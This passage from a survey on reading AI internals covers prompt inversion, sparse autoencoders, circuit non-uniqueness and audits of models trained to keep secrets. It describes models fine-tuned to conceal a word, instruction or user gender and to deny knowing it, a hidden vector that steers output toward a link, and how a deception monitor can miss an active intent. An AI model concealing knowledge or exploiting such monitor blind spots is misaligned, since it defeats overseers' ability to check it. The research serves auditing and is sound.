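The equations can also be nearly redundant, like the readings of neighbouring electrodes. Nazir and colleagues got worse results with the first tokens in the vocabulary than with a random selection of slightly more tokens than the hidden state has dimensions, probably because the rows for some of the first tokens are almost linearly dependent. It is easy to choose other tokens, whereas a neurologist cannot move the electrodes to where the signals differ more.

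### From probabilities back to the prompt

Nazir and colleagues tested how much the final hidden state, at the end of a model's computation, retains of the prompt. They trained a second language model to reconstruct a hidden prompt from the sequence of final states that a target model passes through while writing its answer. The table shows how often they recovered the whole prompt word for word from Llama 2 Chat, a 2023 model, using 64 tokens of output.

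| Test prompts | Best earlier method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind as the training prompts | 23.4% | 51.1% |
| Requests for code | 16.9% | 60.5% |
| Conversations about helpful and harmful requests | 6.6% | 13.0% |

A version using a single output step recovered 24.3 per cent of the prompts in the first row. Longer outputs help because models tend to repeat or paraphrase their prompts. In one example, the word "afraid" in the prompt became recoverable only after the model wrote "fear".

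Like the networks trained to invert EEG, the reconstructing model relies on its training examples to fill in what its input does not determine. It also learns patterns specific to the model whose outputs it was trained on. A version trained on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat scored 84 out of 100 for overlap with the true prompt on that model, but only 47 on the 13-billion-parameter model. A failed reconstruction is therefore only weak evidence that the information is missing from the outputs.

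### Different prompts, different states

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, with probability one, two different prompts lead to different hidden states at the last position in a standard language model. That hidden state therefore almost certainly identifies the prompt.

The proof is easiest to follow with a model that has a single weight θ. Suppose one prompt leads to the state θ² and another to the state θ. The two states are equal only when θ is 0 or 1, and a weight drawn at random from a continuous range has probability zero of being either value.

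In a real model, the difference between two prompts' states is a real-analytic function of the weights, meaning that near any point it equals a convergent power series. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. A single choice of weights that gives the two prompts different states rules out the first case, and one such choice makes an attention head attend almost entirely to the first token that differs. There are finitely many prompts up to a fixed length, so the chance that any two share a state is still zero. Training preserves this, because a step of gradient descent can stretch or bend a region of possible weights but cannot flatten it into a set with no volume.

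The theorem requires smooth components and random starting weights. Anyone who builds a model by hand can create a collision, for instance by giving two tokens the same vector. The theorem also assumes activations have unlimited precision. Suppose a hidden state has 5,000 numbers stored with 16 bits each, or 80,000 bits in all. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries up to 16.6 bits, so beyond about 4,800 tokens there are more possible prompts than hidden states, and some prompts must share a state.

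Two different prompts with the same last state are unlikely to turn up by chance. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last states of 100,000 prompts in six models, about 5 billion pairs per test, and found no collisions. They then took the ten prompts with the closest states, added every possible next token to each, and again found no collisions among more than 343 billion pairs per model.

The distance between hidden states matters as much as whether they differ. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) proves that if the closest two states are a distance m apart, any disturbance smaller than m/2 leaves all of them distinguishable, while a larger one can merge two. In tests on Llama 3 and Qwen models, rounding the activations to 8 bits caused no collisions, but rounding them to 4 bits caused a small number, mostly in deeper layers. Von Strauss also found that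 hidden states move less per changed token as prompts get longer. This is partly because the measure divides by the number of differing tokens, which is larger for unrelated long texts.

### Why a unique answer can still be out of reach

The prompt is straightforward to recover from a model's weights and the hidden states at every position of one layer. In these models, the state at a given position depends only on the tokens up to that point, so Nikolaou and colleagues try candidates for the first token until one reproduces the first state, then do the same for the second, and so on. For a 20-token prompt and GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257, this takes at most about a million trials. They used gradients to choose promising candidates and recovered all 100 test prompts exactly from GPT-2 Small, in an average of 28 seconds each.

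A wrong reconstruction can also be detected. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) used a slower search that recovered between 66.9 and 97.5 per cent of ten-token prompts, depending on how many candidates they checked. Most of the mistakes were common function words, whose vectors lie close together. When they ran the recovered tokens through GPT-2, the accumulated mismatch with the true states was about ten orders of magnitude larger for a wrong prompt than for a correct one. In EEG, by contrast, a wrong source pattern can fit the readings perfectly.

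If only the last position's state is available, a search cannot confirm the tokens one at a time. There are about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token prompts, and Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient search for this case to future work. In *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, Bell (2026) used trained decoders on GPT-2 Small to compare recovery from every position's state with recovery from one. Given the states at all 32 positions of a middle layer, a decoder recovered 94 per cent of the prompts exactly. Given a single state, a decoder recovered no prompts exactly and got only 7.8 per cent of the tokens right, although by the theorem that state identifies the prompt.

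Generated text reveals less about the hidden state h than logits or probabilities do. If a program always picks the most likely token, logits of (2, 1, 0) and (2.5, 1, 0) produce the same token. If it samples tokens according to their probabilities, a tester can estimate those probabilities by repeating the prompt, but solving for h requires the probabilities of thousands of tokens, many of them very rare. Estimating a probability of one in a million to within about 10 per cent takes around 100 million samples.

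### What a few logits retain

Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, tested how much information remains when only the highest logits are available. They showed images of coloured shapes to three models that accept pictures and asked questions such as whether the image contained a blue cylinder, to be answered in one word. They then trained linear probes to predict properties of the image from different parts of the model's computation. These are the accuracies, in per cent, for the object in question with the model Qwen3-VL-8B:

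| What the probe could use | Colour | Shape | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (chance) | 12 | 33 | 50 |
| Two logits, for "yes" and "no" | 14 | 37 | 56 |
| 30–40 logits | 84 | 87 | 73 |
| 500–600 logits | 85 | 100 | 87 |
| Hidden state, best layer | 85 | 100 | 89 |
| Only the 20 highest logits visible | 48 | 64 | 67 |

The question always named the shape and sometimes the colour, so part of this information came from the words rather than the picture. But the probes also predicted, less accurately, properties that the question had not mentioned. Information about the rest of the image was lost sooner as the probes were given fewer logits. Their average error in the number of other objects was 0.60 from the hidden state, 0.84 from 500–600 logits and 1.78 from two logits, compared with 2.00 for a guess.

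A complete set of logits has to contain all the information in the final hidden state, since the logits are a linear function of that state. More surprisingly, a few dozen logits for a yes-or-no question carry a lot of information that isn't needed for the answer. However, the probes learned to extract this information from labelled examples. They beat chance with 100 examples, and their accuracy levelled off at around 5,000. A tester looking for an unknown aim would not have outputs labelled with that aim. A probe's success also does not show where in the network the information sits, or whether the model uses it.

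### Sensitive directions and informative ones

Bell examined how a hidden state arranges the information that determines the next token and the information that distinguishes one prompt from another. For each of ten models, Bell used gradients to find the 128 directions in a middle layer's hidden state along which a small change most affects the next-token probabilities. In Mistral-7B, whose hidden states have 4,096 dimensions, these directions accounted for more than 99 per cent of the measured sensitivity.

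Deleting those 128 directions changed Mistral's next-token probabilities by only 0.06 nats, which makes a typical likely token about 6 per cent less probable. Deleting all the other directions instead changed the probabilities of Mistral and two 14-billion-parameter models by 5 to 10 nats, and a change of 5 nats makes a typical likely token about 150 times less probable. Sensitivity to small nudges was therefore a poor guide to the effect of a large change, and the same weakness limits estimates based on the Jacobian. The pattern was reversed in the older GPT-2 models.

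The estimate of Mistral's sensitive directions came from only 200 texts, and different halves of a sample that size gave different directions. If some of the 128 directions were wrong, deleting them would do little harm. But two smaller models, tested with 2,000 texts, showed the same pattern, so unstable estimates are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Two prompts' states also differ about as much along the sensitive directions as along randomly chosen ones. Across the ten models, the share of the distance between two states that lay in the 128 sensitive directions was close to √(128/d), the share expected for 128 random directions, where d is the size of the hidden state. For Mistral, this is about 18 per cent. Most of the difference between two prompts' states therefore lies in directions where small changes barely affect the next token. These directions resemble the null space in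 EEG, except that their effect is weak rather than zero, and a larger change or a later token may reveal them.

This information is also hard to remove. Bell added random noise to hidden states in 1,536 combinations of model, layer and noise type. In every combination, either the model chose its original next token less than half the time, or an attacker picked the right prompt from a list of candidates more than half the time. Confining the noise to a few directions does not help, because an attacker who knows those directions can ignore them and use the rest.

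### When different states produce the same text

Control engineers call a system observable if its outputs determine its internal state. Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2024), in *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models*, applied this idea to a tester who sees only text. (By "feelings" they mean internal activity that the text does not reveal, and they do not suggest that the models are sentient.)

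A model's activations are a fixed function of its weights and the tokens in its context window, the stretch of text it can take into account. For a given model, the whole text, including the prompt, therefore determines the activations. Even an unknown prompt stops mattering once the model has written enough to push it out of the window. But a tester who can see all the text still cannot calculate the activations without the weights.

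The guarantee fails if the model has a system prompt, an instruction from its provider that stays in the window and the user cannot see. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-7B 100 different system prompts, each a single token, and had the models always choose the most likely next token. The largest group of system prompts that still led to identical text after 100 tokens of output contained about 35 per cent of them for GPT-2 and 20 per cent for LLaMA-2-7B. When each system prompt was instead a vector made by averaging ten random tokens, the figures were 70 and 15 per cent.

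The internal trajectories within these groups differed, as we would expect from the later theorem by Nikolaou and colleagues. The differences disappeared when the model used its logits to choose a single word.

A better query can bring some of them out. For GPT-2, the researchers used gradients to search for a query that would make the outputs under 1,000 possible system prompts as different as possible. With that query, the largest group of system prompts producing identical text shrank to about 1 per cent of the total, or around ten. However, the search could use any vector as the query, and a tester who can only type words could not enter most of those vectors. Whether a better query could separate every system prompt is an open problem.

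These are early results from small models, and the one-token system prompts were artificial. A real system prompt may be hundreds of words long and affect the text in many more ways. Probabilities also help, but not enough to recover such prompts reliably. With the method of Nazir and colleagues, the overlap between recovered and true system prompts for Llama 2 Chat was 38 out of 100 on one collection and 34 on another, compared with 89 for ordinary prompts. Training on 50 examples from each collection raised the scores to 51 and 44.

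A provider could also exploit the ambiguity. Liu and colleagues constructed a hidden vector that made LLaMA-2-7B answer a question about the dangers of language models with the same opening sentence as under a harmless system prompt, and then direct the reader to a link. No analysis of the text could have distinguished the two cases before the outputs diverged.

Liu and colleagues prove that if a model feeds vectors instead of words back to itself as memory, even all of its outputs may not be enough to determine its internal states. In a simple version of GPT-2 with this kind of memory, up to 80 per cent of the memory settings they tried produced the same text.

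### Recovering the weights

A tester who could work out a model's weights from its behaviour could calculate every activation. But behaviour never fully determines the weights, because shuffling a hidden layer's neurons along with their weights leaves the output unchanged. *Finite Probes Suffice* (2026) notes that each hidden layer can be shuffled independently. If the neurons apply tanh, reversing the signs of the weights into and out of a neuron also leaves the output unchanged. For example, 3 tanh(x) equals −3 tanh(−x).

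Héctor Sussmann in 1992 and Charles Fefferman in 1994 studied whether symmetries like these are the only ambiguity. Their work belongs to a line of theorems showing that a network's weights can be recovered from its input-output behaviour, under assumptions about its architecture and the function each neuron applies. *Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention* (Konda, 2026) proves a result of this kind for networks made only of attention layers.

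An attention layer replaces each token's vector with a weighted average of all the tokens' vectors, using weights calculated from the product of the query and key matrices. Only the product affects the output, so query and key values of 2 and 3 give the same output as 1 and 6. Konda shows that for almost all parameter values, the network's behaviour determines this product for every layer, expressed in terms of the original input, along with the combined effect of the remaining matrices.

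In one exception, a layer makes all the tokens' vectors identical. Every later layer then averages identical vectors and returns the same vector, whatever its weights, so more queries or greater precision can't reveal those weights.

Near such a collapse, the weights still affect the output, but the effect is barely measurable. Konda multiplied all the query and key weights by a small number t and calculated how strongly the outputs respond to changes in each layer's weights. With standard softmax attention, the response shrinks in proportion to t in the first layer, t⁵ in the second, t¹⁷ in the third and t⁵³ in the fourth. Halving t halves the response for the first layer but divides the response for the fourth by about 9 quadrillion. In a four-layer test with t at 0.02, the weakest response was about 4 × 10⁻⁹². The layer closest to the output is the hardest to detect because the earlier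 layers have already made the tokens nearly alike, whereas in EEG the sources closest to the sensors produce the strongest signals.

Noise makes the problem worse. In another test, Konda assumed that every weight was known except one in the final layer, and estimated that weight from a single noisy output. The typical error was 0.5 per cent with noise of about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, and rose to 131 per cent with noise a thousand times larger, which is still less than one part in a million.

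Unlike working language models, the networks in these theorems have one attention head per layer, no multi-layer perceptrons, and no residual connections, which add a layer's output to its input. Residual connections can prevent tokens from becoming alike, so the loss of sensitivity may be much milder in real models, but Konda leaves the question open. The main theorem also assumes exact outputs for a continuous range of input vectors, whereas a user can enter only tokens from a fixed list.

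Under the theorem's conditions, a smooth network's outputs over a small region of ordinary inputs determine its outputs everywhere else, including on a hidden trigger that nobody has tried. But the outputs must be known exactly, because two such networks could agree to a hundred decimal places on every input in that region and still respond differently to the trigger.

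## Attributing activity when the internals can be read

Even with full access, an investigator sees a hidden state only as a list of perhaps 5,000 unlabelled numbers. They still have to infer which concepts those numbers represent and which parts of the network produce a given behaviour. Both are inverse problems in which several incompatible answers can fit all the data.

### More concepts than neurons

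Researchers usually look for features rather than single neurons. Features are directions in activation space that each correspond to one concept. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more features than its hidden state has dimensions. A space with 5,000 dimensions can hold only 5,000 directions at right angles to one another, but it can hold far more that are nearly at right angles. If only a few features are active at a time, they interfere with each other very little.

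Under this hypothesis, a hidden state x is a weighted sum of feature directions:

x = Df

D is a matrix with one column per feature, and f lists how strongly each feature is active. The equation for x has the same form as the EEG equation, with D in place of the lead field and f in place of the sources. With 5,000 activations and 100,000 features, there are 20 unknowns per activation, so infinitely many choices of f give the same x.

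Software can record x almost exactly, so the readings are much better than an EEG's. But neurologists can calculate the lead field from anatomy and physics, whereas AI researchers don't know D in advance and have to learn it from a large collection of activations while also estimating f.

The equation may also be wrong. Barez and colleagues describe superposition as a hypothesis, because neurons can respond to unrelated things even in a network with enough neurons for every feature. Some concepts may also not correspond to single directions. For example, activations sometimes form a circle, which could be one two-dimensional feature. But *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that several correlated one-dimensional features, compressed into one layer, can produce the same shape.

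### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose D is known and has three columns, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.707, 0.707), and the hidden state is x = (0.707, 0.707). These are three of the lists f that reproduce x exactly:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Sum of squares | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum norm | 0.354 | 0.354 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.207 |
| Sparse (L1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
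| Features 1 and 2 only | 0.707 | 0.707 | 0 | 1 | 1.414 |

The minimum-norm formula spreads the activity over all three features, as it does with brain sources. The L1 penalty, which the minimum-current estimate also uses, selects feature 3 alone. If only feature 3 was active, the sparse answer is right. But if features 1 and 2 were each active at 0.707, x would be the same and the sparse answer would be wrong about all three features. This is the ghost-source error again, in which two active sources are mistaken for a third.

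With these columns, the L1 rule never reports features 1 and 2 as active together. Whenever both are positive, replacing equal amounts of each with feature 3 gives the same x with a lower total.

*Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) gives a standard condition for trusting a sparse answer. It depends on the size of the smallest set of columns in which one column is a weighted sum of the others. If that set has more than 2m columns, only one combination of m or fewer features can produce a given x. In the example the smallest such set has three columns, so m can be at most 1. A researcher who knows that only one feature was active can therefore be sure which one it was, but there is no guarantee with two active features.

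A larger space can allow more active features, up to 2,500 with 5,000 dimensions, where the smallest dependent set could have as many as 5,001 columns. But finding that set is computationally infeasible for a large matrix, so researchers rely on simpler conditions, such as requiring all the columns to point in clearly different directions. Barez and colleagues think language models probably violate this condition, because many of the models' concepts are related.

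### Learning the directions

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, gave conditions under which the data determine both D and f, apart from unavoidable ambiguities such as the order of the features. When those conditions hold, any method that reconstructs the data with sufficiently sparse lists must find the original features.

The data may not meet such conditions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that reconstruction alone cannot reliably separate two features that always occur together. In the example, if features 1 and 2 always rose by equal amounts, every hidden state would lie on one line, and a single column, (0.707, 0.707), would reconstruct all of them.

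The preference for sparsity can create a feature that the network doesn't have. Suppose the network has only features 1 and 2, each either off or at 0.707. A third of inputs activate feature 1, a third activate feature 2, and a third activate both. With the two true columns, the average sum of absolute values is 0.943. Adding the false column (0.707, 0.707) lowers it to 0.805 and keeps the reconstruction exact, so training would favour adding it.

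Barez and colleagues describe a related error in real models, called absorption. A feature for words that start with S may not activate on the word "short", because a more specific feature for "short" has absorbed part of its direction. Anyone using the general feature to detect words that start with S would then miss "short".

### Sparse autoencoders

The usual tool for learning D from a language model is a sparse autoencoder, a small network with two steps. The encoder multiplies the hidden state by a matrix, adds a constant to each result and sets negative values to zero, which gives f. The decoder multiplies f by D to reconstruct the hidden state. In the standard version, training adjusts both steps to minimise

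‖x − Df‖² + α × (sum of the entries of f)

averaged over many hidden states. This is the minimum-norm total with an L1 penalty instead of squares, except that D is also adjustable. Researchers usually fix the length of each column of D at 1. Otherwise, training could evade the penalty by shrinking f and enlarging D. A version called TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest entries of f.

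Older methods search for the best f separately for every x, which is too slow for the amount of data involved. The encoder is fast, but *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that it is too simple to find the solutions that the uniqueness theorems cover. A theorem about sparse solutions therefore doesn't guarantee what an autoencoder will return.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four sparse autoencoder designs on artificial activations with known features. For the features, they generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made about 20 active at a time. They gave each autoencoder the correct number of features and level of sparsity.

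When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them. The other three designs recovered almost none, although they reproduced about 67 per cent of the variation in the activations. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, all four designs reproduced about 71 per cent of the variation. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the others only 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them common ones.

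A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the features are right, just as a misplaced dipole can fit an EEG well. The bias towards common features is a particular problem when looking for anomalies, since a hidden trigger would probably be rare. But TopK's near-perfect score in the easier test shows that the activations can contain the information even when other designs fail to extract it. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) likewise distinguishes what sparse coding could recover in principle from what autoencoders recover in practice.

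### Do the same features come back?

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, but researchers can train several autoencoders on it from different random starting weights and check whether they learn the same features. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports this test on the 2024 model Llama 3 8B. Only 30 per cent of the roughly 131,000 features in an autoencoder also appeared in autoencoders with different starting weights.

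In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. They counted a feature as recurring in another autoencoder if that autoencoder had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. About 52 per cent of features recurred in at least 95 per cent of the other autoencoders, and about 10 per cent recurred in at most 5 per cent.

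The matching rule is fairly loose. Features 1 and 3 in the example have a cosine of 0.707, so they would count as the same feature. But in a space with hundreds of dimensions, two random directions almost never come that close, so chance can't explain the matches.

Removing the stable features harmed GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, which tended to respond to capital letters, punctuation or fragments of words. Longer training made more of the features stable, but about 8 per cent were still unstable after ten times the usual amount of data.

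In different runs, the unstable features filled much the same region of activation space, so they were not just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions, placing 20 of the features in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly. They also recovered the same plane across runs, but with different directions within it, so a feature from the plane had only about a 25 per cent chance of reappearing in another run.

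Features that recur across runs can still be wrong. In the three-feature example, every run with the same D and an L1 penalty would return feature 3, even if features 1 and 2 had produced the hidden state. Gerasimov and colleagues found that autoencoders with an L1 penalty were more consistent than TopK autoencoders. About 81 per cent of the L1 autoencoders' features were stable, but these autoencoders reproduced only 83 per cent of the variation in the activations, compared with 89 per cent for TopK at a similar sparsity.

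### Features in random networks

Another check is to apply the same method to a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on both trained and randomised versions of the Pythia language models. They had another language model describe each feature from examples of text that activated it, and tested whether the description could be used to identify other activating examples.

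In the larger models, the descriptions scored about as well for random networks as for trained ones. A network with random weights still gives each token its own pattern of activations, so an autoencoder can find a feature that responds to a single word, and such a feature is easy to describe. When Heap and colleagues replaced each token's vector with fresh noise every time it appeared, the scores fell to near chance.

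In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as we would expect if they represented more abstract concepts, while in the random networks they continued to respond to one or a few tokens. The scores did not reflect this difference.

Recurrence is a better guide than description scores. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a random GPT-2, most of the features did not recur, although their descriptions could still score well.

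Korznikov and colleagues randomised the autoencoder instead of the language model. They fixed parts of it at random values, or kept its directions close to their random starting points, and trained the rest on Gemma-2-2B. These restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for editing facts in the model, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained autoencoders. High scores on these tests therefore cannot show that the features are the model's own, though the fully trained features may still be meaningful.

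### The dead salmon test

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Because a standard analysis did not correct for the number of places it tested, it found places in the salmon's brain where the signal appeared to track the people's emotions.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a test for similar false findings in AI. The researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to B copies with random weights, then calculates

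p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 100 random copies, the smallest possible p is 1/101, or about 0.01.

The paper applies this test to probes on BERT, an early language model. Probes distinguished positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance at every layer, but they were not significantly better than probes on the random copies at any layer. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only the middle layers passed.

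In a third experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M. This time the random copies kept the trained token vectors and randomised only the layers above them. The token vectors alone accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in location, and passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38 per cent. The trained layers did better, and the difference was clearly significant by the last layers.

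The test measures what training has added, so a layer can fail it and still contain the information. Even a random network can pass on the word "terrible" from a film review, and a probe can use it. The result also depends on which parts of the network the researcher randomises.

Passing the test is also not enough, because two incompatible explanations of a trained network could both pass. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two reasons for this. The first is underspecification, where many explanations fit the data. In the three-feature example, the network used one particular combination of features, but the hidden state is not enough to identify it. The remedy is to allow fewer explanations, for example only very sparse ones. The second is overdetermination, where the network itself contains several mechanisms, each sufficient to produce the behaviour. The remedy is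 to intervene on the network in more ways.

### What interventions add

In an intervention, the researcher changes an activation, runs the rest of the network and observes the output. In a simple example from the dead-salmon paper, two internal units, A and B, each copy an input X, which is either 0 or 1. The output is 1 if either unit is 1.

| Intervention | Output when X is 0 | Output when X is 1 |
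|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| Set A to 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Set B to 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Set both to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set A to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Set B to 1 | 1 | 1 |

A researcher who switches off one unit at a time will see no change and may conclude that neither unit matters. One who looks for the smallest part of the network that reproduces the behaviour will find that either A or B alone is enough. Preferring the simpler explanation does not help, because the two are equally simple. But setting either unit to 1 when X is 0 changes the output, so only an explanation that includes both units predicts every row of the table.

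In a large network, nobody knows in advance which components can compensate for each other. With 1,000 components, there are 499,500 pairs to test and about 166 million groups of three. Some components may also compensate for each other only on certain inputs. Researchers have observed this kind of redundancy in language models and call it the hydra effect. When they remove a component that seemed important, the model behaves much as before.

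Interventions can also mislead in the opposite direction, because changing an activation may open a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. The effect on the output is then real, but it doesn't explain the network's ordinary behaviour.

In the three-feature example, a researcher can intervene on the hidden state to learn how later layers use (0.707, 0.707), but not whether it came from feature 3 or from features 1 and 2, because the later layers receive the same two numbers either way. Suppose a later neuron adds the two numbers, subtracts 1 and outputs the result if it is positive. Its output is 0.414, and it drops to zero if the researcher sets either number to zero. This neuron responds to the combination, which supports treating feature 3 as a unit. If two later neurons instead pass the numbers to separate outputs, setting the first number to zero changes only the first output,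 and features 1 and 2 are the better description of that network.

### Counting the explanations of a small network

Interventions sometimes leave more than one possible explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough for a computer to check a huge number of possible explanations. Their main example had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. It computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

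The researchers first looked for circuits, subsets of the neurons and connections that still compute XOR when everything else is removed. They found 85. They then tried to label each neuron in a circuit with a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that matched its activations. Each circuit had about 536 valid sets of labels on average, which makes 45,543 explanations in total.

The number is large partly because an activation can take many values, whereas a logic gate outputs only 0 or 1. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1 for inputs (0, 0), 0.3 for (0, 1), 0.6 for (1, 0) and 0.9 for (1, 1). If values above 0.2 count as 1, the neuron computes OR. With a threshold of 0.75 it computes AND, and with 0.45 it copies the first input. Some of the explanations may therefore be different labels for the same activity rather than different mechanisms.

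Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and searching the network for neurons that carry out their steps. To test each match, they copied activations from a run on one input into a run on another and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms had matches that passed this test perfectly, 159 in total.

The results left four questions without a unique answer: which part of the network computes XOR, what the neurons in that part do, which algorithm the network follows, and where in the network each algorithm's steps take place.

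The problem got worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches between algorithms and neurons rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one labelled circuit. The circuit counts are underestimates because the team skipped circuits that used most of the network.

But these networks had a very simple task, with only four possible input combinations. When the team trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, but adding gates beyond four did not reduce it significantly further. A language model performs far more tasks and may have less spare capacity for each.

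Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the final layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. But those layers contain only ten neurons, so the result is weak evidence about larger circuits. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should have to show why.

### Does an explanation have to be unique?

One reply is that an explanation only has to predict what a network will do and help people control it. Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics describe the world differently but make the same predictions, and physicists use both. Paulo and Belrose similarly call the features of sparse autoencoders a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a complete list of what the model uses. Méloux and colleagues accept that prediction and control may be enough, depending on what the explanation is for.

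*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* largely agrees, but asks researchers to state which predictions an explanation should get right and to compare it with random networks. Otherwise, a method could seem useful even if a random version would do just as well.

Control can be a demanding standard, though. In the two-unit example, the explanation that A copies the input to the output perfectly predicts the network's ordinary behaviour. But if someone relied on that explanation to switch the behaviour off, they would disable A and nothing would change. They would also need to know about B.

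Monitoring has a similar problem. Suppose feature 1 in the three-feature example represents an intention to deceive, and a monitor raises an alarm whenever it is active. If features 1 and 2 are both active at 0.707, the sparse answer gives feature 1 a value of zero, so the monitor raises no alarm. A probe that measures how far the hidden state points along feature 1 would read 0.707 and raise the alarm. But it would also read 0.707, and raise a false alarm, when only feature 3 was active. Both explanations predict the same next token, so predictive accuracy cannot show which monitor is right.

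Researchers who need a unique answer can change the network. Barez and colleagues describe recent work in which researchers train a language model further, together with its autoencoder, while keeping the feature directions at right angles. Each hidden state then has only one decomposition into features. However, that decomposition describes the retrained model, and the extra training may have altered or removed the anomaly the investigator was looking for.

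## Tests with anomalies planted in language models

Researchers can train a language model to keep a secret, respond to a trigger or pursue an undisclosed aim, then check whether investigators who have not been told what was planted can find it. Like a current injected through electrodes in a patient's brain, a planted anomaly may be easier or harder to find than one that arises by itself.

### Secrets that a model will not admit

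Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model to keep a secret. One gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never writes it. Another follows an instruction written in Base64, a code that turns text into a string of letters and digits, without revealing the instruction. The third answers questions as if it knows whether the user is a man or a woman, but denies knowing. A smaller language model, acting as the auditor, had one guess at the word or the gender and five at the instruction.

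The researchers gave the auditor evidence from one technique at a time. The best output-only technique was prefilling, in which the investigator writes the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and the model finishes it. In a variant, the model writes the user's next message, where its training in secrecy may not apply. The full-access techniques included sparse autoencoders and the logit lens. The logit lens applies the model's final step to a hidden state from a middle layer and lists the tokens that score highest.

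When the auditor asked directly for the secret, the prefilling techniques succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time for the gender and the encoded instruction. The full-access techniques also beat guessing from the text alone for these two secrets, but by a smaller margin. Almost no technique worked for the secret word, though prefilling did notably better when the researchers asked for the word in another language, because training had mainly suppressed the English one.

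Cywiński and colleagues explain the weaker results with full access by pointing out that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret. The secret may then be absent from the activations, just as an epilepsy patient may have no discharges during a recording. With ordinary prompts, which the model needed its secret to answer, information from the activations significantly improved the auditor's guesses in most cases. The same kind of information from the model before the secret was planted gave almost no help.

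### Translating activations into words

The logit lens produces only a list of tokens. Newer methods train a second language model to describe activations in sentences. An activation oracle answers questions about an activation, such as which word the inspected model is hiding. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes the activation without a specific question.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build an NLA from two copies of the model they want to study. The first copy, the verbaliser, turns a hidden state h into a text z of fewer than 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, turns the text back into a hidden state r(z). Training minimises the average of

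‖h − r(z)‖²

Their NLAs reproduced 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations.

Like a source map, a description can fit the data well and still be wrong. A verbaliser could score well by copying the text that the model had just read, since that text produced the activation. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) point out this possibility in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. They also report that, after the early stages of training, the descriptions became less useful for dating a piece of prose or naming the technique behind a mathematical answer, even though the reconstructions kept improving.

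A correct description may also come from the verbaliser's own knowledge. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this with questions such as which currency a country uses. A verbaliser given the activations of Llama 3.1 8B answered 64 per cent correctly, as did the same kind of model given only the input text. With a second model, Ministral, the scores were 61 per cent from the activations and 68 per cent from the text alone. Tests like these cannot show that reading the activations adds anything.

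A planted secret makes a fairer test because the input text does not contain it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test on groups of three models, each trained to hint at a different secret word. At positions where all three had been given identical text, the verbaliser named the correct word 12 to 25 per cent of the time and another model's word at most 2.8 per cent of the time. The descriptions therefore carried information from the activations. But most of them did not include the correct word, so an auditor who did not already know it would have to identify it from the minority that did.

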